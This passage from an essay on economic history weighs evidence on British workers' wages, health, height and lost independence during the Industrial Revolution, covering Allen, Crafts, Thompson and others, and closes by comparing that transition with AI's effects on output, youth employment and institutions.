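Crafts is right about which prices the formula needs. But Allen had also checked his result using incomes in current prices and found a smaller fall in labour's share, from 50 to 45 percent between 1801 and 1841, so whether the share fell is not quite settled. Crafts's correction weakens the claim that employers took the gains from their workers, but it does not make the workers' gains any larger, because those depended on the prices of bread and the other things they bought.

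### Shorter lives and shorter men

Death rates are a more direct measure of welfare than wages. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 37 years in 1790 to 40 by the mid-1820s, then hardly changed for half a century. But it fell in the big industrial cities. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that it dropped from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s in the largest cities outside London. Lindert and Williamson accepted that Manchester and Liverpool may have become deadlier but argued that longer lives elsewhere made up for it. This holds for the average, but longer lives elsewhere did not compensate families in Manchester.

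Adult height is another useful measure, because children who are hungry, ill or overworked grow less. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory studied the records of military recruits and estimated how many short men were missing because the army had rejected them. They concluded in 1990 that average height rose for men born up to the early nineteenth century and then fell for those born towards the middle of it. John Komlos, using similar records, thought that heights began to fall earlier, in the late eighteenth century. Both findings give reason to doubt that higher wages meant healthier children.

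### Thompson's argument

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the historian E. P. Thompson accepted that average material standards rose slightly between 1790 and 1840. But he argued that these years were a "catastrophic experience" for most working people, who faced more insecurity and harsher exploitation. Coal miners earned higher real wages, but they worked longer and harder for them and were worn out before forty. Domestic servants ate and dressed a little better than before, yet a hand-loom weaver close to starvation still thought himself above them.

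Thompson quotes a Manchester cotton spinner who addressed the public during a strike in 1818. The spinner could legally leave a master who paid too little, but the large employers for miles around had agreed not to hire anyone whose last master had not discharged him. If he asked the parish for relief, it threatened him with prison. Spinners started work at six years old, and their day ran from five in the morning until eight or nine at night. Anyone a few minutes late lost a quarter of a day's pay. Their wives had once earned 8 to 12 shillings a week by cleaning raw cotton at home while they cooked and looked after their families. After a machine took over that work, the factory offered them 4 or 5 shillings a week for working there all day.

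Thompson uses this and similar evidence to list what people lost. Workers lost their independence and status, control over their time, and a family life organised around work at home. Children lost much of their childhood. In the countryside, enclosure turned common land into private farms, and villagers lost customary rights such as grazing a cow or gathering fuel.

Lindert and Williamson admitted that they had no way to weigh such losses against higher pay. They pointed out, however, that people kept moving to industrial towns, and that unskilled workers in Manchester earned about 65 percent more than farm labourers in East Anglia. Migration shows that many people thought the towns were their best option, but not that they were better off than their parents, whose way of life may no longer have been open to them.

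Thompson notes that wages were a secondary issue in many of the fiercest disputes of the early 1830s. The miners of the north-east, for example, struck in 1831 over job security, child labour and "tommy shops", the company stores where they had to spend their pay.

### Which losses became numbers

Historians have since measured several of the losses on Thompson's list. Hans-Joachim Voth estimated working time from what witnesses told criminal courts they were doing when the crime happened, and concluded that the working year had become longer. Allen did not adjust for this, and says some of the rise in productivity he reports may come from people working more. Longer hours could affect wages just as much. If a man earned 12 percent more by working 20 percent longer (an invented figure), his hourly pay fell by about 7 percent.

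Humphries went through more than 600 autobiographies by working men and noted when each had started work. She found that child labour became more common, and began at younger ages, in the decades around 1800.

Only part of the value of customary rights can be measured. A historian can estimate the value of the milk and firewood a family got from the common and add it to their income. But keeping a cow on the common also allowed a labourer to turn down work on bad terms, and the value of the milk does not include that.

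Independence is the hardest to measure, and wage statistics can hide its loss. Lindert and Williamson left out the self-employed, so a weaver who gave up his own business to work for an employer would appear in their figures only as an additional wage earner. If his new job paid more than the average wage, he would raise that average. Historians could count the people who made this change, but the count would not show how much each of them had lost, and if independence and income are incommensurable, there is no rate for converting that loss into income.

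Descriptions helped statisticians decide what to look for, and some of the best later statistics are counts of testimony. Better statistics can replace descriptions for much of this purpose, but they can't show what a loss meant to the person who suffered it. Readers need descriptions to understand that before deciding how much weight the loss deserves.

Testimony has its own biases. The cotton spinner wrote during a strike, and Thompson calls his address one side's case. The economic historian John Clapham, an optimist, reread a book of travels in France 25 years after marking up his copy, and found that he had marked every wretched Frenchman and passed over many of the happy ones. Witnesses also disagree. Emma Griffin read several hundred working-class autobiographies for *Liberty's Dawn* (2013) and found many men who remembered industrial work as a liberation from poverty and dependence.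 A historian who quotes only one kind of witness makes the same error as a statistician who uses an unrepresentative sample.

A better calculation can sometimes settle a disagreement. Clapham estimated the national average farm wage by averaging the county figures without weighting them by the number of labourers in each county. J. L. Hammond, a pessimist, showed that 60 percent of labourers lived in counties where pay was below Clapham's average, and Clapham accepted the correction.

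### Institutions or capital

By Allen's figures, real wages rose 123 percent between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose 90 percent. He attributes both the pause and the recovery to the supply of capital. The new inventions made workers more productive only when employers invested in machines, and the growing towns needed investment in houses and streets. Employers could not easily substitute labour for capital. Allen estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2, which means that if wages rose 10 percent relative to the cost of capital, firms would increase capital per worker by only 2 percent.

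Capital was therefore scarce, and the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent a year to more than 20. Workers saved almost nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their income, so higher profits raised investment from about 6 percent of national income in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s. By the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise along with productivity. When Allen reran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to equip. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth cannot explain the pause by itself.

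Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give more credit to institutions. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that workers benefited because later technologies created new kinds of work and because unions and the vote gave workers the power to claim a share of the gains. An 1833 law barred children under nine from most textile mills and provided for inspectors to enforce it, and an 1847 law limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day. Many working men in the towns got the vote in 1867, and unions gained secure legal status in 1871.

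The timing supports Allen's account, because wages began their long rise before most workers had a vote or a lawful union. Unions could raise wages earlier, though. Thompson says organised workers won undoubted increases in real wages between 1832 and 1834. The government, magistrates and employers then broke the unions, even though trade was good for several more years.

For health and childhood, the case for institutions is much stronger. Individual workers could not buy sewers, even when their wages rose. Szreter argues that city death rates fell in the later nineteenth century largely because councils invested in clean water and drains, often after long political fights over who should pay. Capital mattered too, since richer cities could afford this more easily, but life expectancy in Manchester stayed low for decades after the city became rich.

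Allen's model does not include unions, factory laws or votes, so its fit to the data cannot show that they had no effect. He also fitted the model to the actual shares of income in 1770 and 1860, which already reflect any effect that institutions had on wages by then.

He concludes that wages could not have kept up with productivity, because income had to shift to property owners before they would save enough. This conclusion depends on how much of their profits the owners spent on themselves. If they save about 20 percent, profits have to be 40 percent of national income to finance investment worth 8 percent of it. If they had saved 30 percent, profits of about 27 percent would have been enough. A government could also have taxed their spending and built the houses and drains itself. The pause in wage growth may have been the likely result of British institutions at the time, but there were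 other ways to pay for an industrial revolution.

### When to judge, and for whom

Thompson remarks that the choice of dates can decide the argument. Starting in 1780 and stopping in 1830 favours the pessimists, and going from 1800 to 1850 favours the optimists. Allen's figures show how much a later date changes the picture:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
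| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |
| 1780 to 1900 | +177% | +150% |

An observer in 1900 could say that wages had nearly kept pace with output. A weaver born in 1780 who died at sixty would have seen almost none of that wage growth, and his great-grandchildren's wages did not compensate him. The whole period can still count as a success if we add up benefits across generations, but anyone who thinks each generation needs to have gained something will judge it more harshly.

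The verdict also depends on what would have happened without industrialisation. Crafts points out that Britain's population grew about 1.1 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, while the pre-industrial economy could have supported growth of less than 0.5 percent a year without a fall in wages. On past experience, this population growth would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Real wages rose by 12 percent instead, so he considers this quite a good outcome. The comparison is less favourable if industrial jobs were one reason the population grew so fast.

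Britain's population grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 18.1 million in 1841. On the impersonal view, the additional 7.6 million people were an enormous gain if their lives were worth living, even if nobody was better off than before. On the person-affecting view, people who would not otherwise have existed add nothing to the case for industrialisation, and the losses of the weavers and their families count for much more.

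Most of the figures also cover only Great Britain. Feinstein found that real wages, allowing for unemployment, rose 21 percent there between about 1780 and the mid-1830s, but only 13 percent when he included Ireland, which was then part of the United Kingdom. No British wage series covers the people who grew the cotton for British mills. By the middle of the nineteenth century most of it came from the United States, where the number of enslaved people rose from about 0.9 million in 1800 to nearly 4 million in 1860. A judgement of the transition that includes them would be far less favourable, even if living conditions in Lancashire were improving.

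### How far the comparison with AI goes

So far, the effect of AI on output is small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his earlier calculation that the economy would hardly have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology, but most of the money goes on imports, which do not add to American output. According to CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, productivity grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to March 2026, after removing the effect of working people and equipment harder.

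The evidence on young workers is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in the total number of jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. As in the 1830s, an average for all workers may look fine while one group does badly. Employment figures don't measure what a graduate loses if she never gets the first job where she would have learned her profession.

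Some writers use Engels' pause as a warning about AI. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* calls that history "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". Crafts also rejects the precedent, because productivity grew slowly then and labour's share did not collapse. These objections give little reassurance about AI, since a technology that spread faster and replaced more labour than steam did could harm workers more.

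Wages may also not recover as they did in the Industrial Revolution. In Allen's model they rose once capital was plentiful, because machines were of little use without workers. If AI systems can do most of what workers do, more capital could reduce labour's share instead of restoring it. Thompson describes a similar pattern in the 1830s, when mill owners began to treat their workers better because they needed a stable and skilled workforce, while employers in the overcrowded hand trades, who could always find someone else, did not.

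*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that the outcome of the AI transition, like that of industrialisation, will depend more on institutions than on the technology. Britain's experience partly supports this, but its institutions had decades to adapt. Output per worker grew by about 0.6 percent a year in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, and more than half a century passed between the first cotton mills and effective factory inspection. If AI compresses a century of change into a decade, laws that took as long to pass would come long after the transition was over.

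Britain could also correct many of its mistakes. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and later made them lawful, and cities that had grown without drains eventually built drains. People who died in the meantime did not benefit, but the survivors could still change the rules, which would not be possible after a lock-in.
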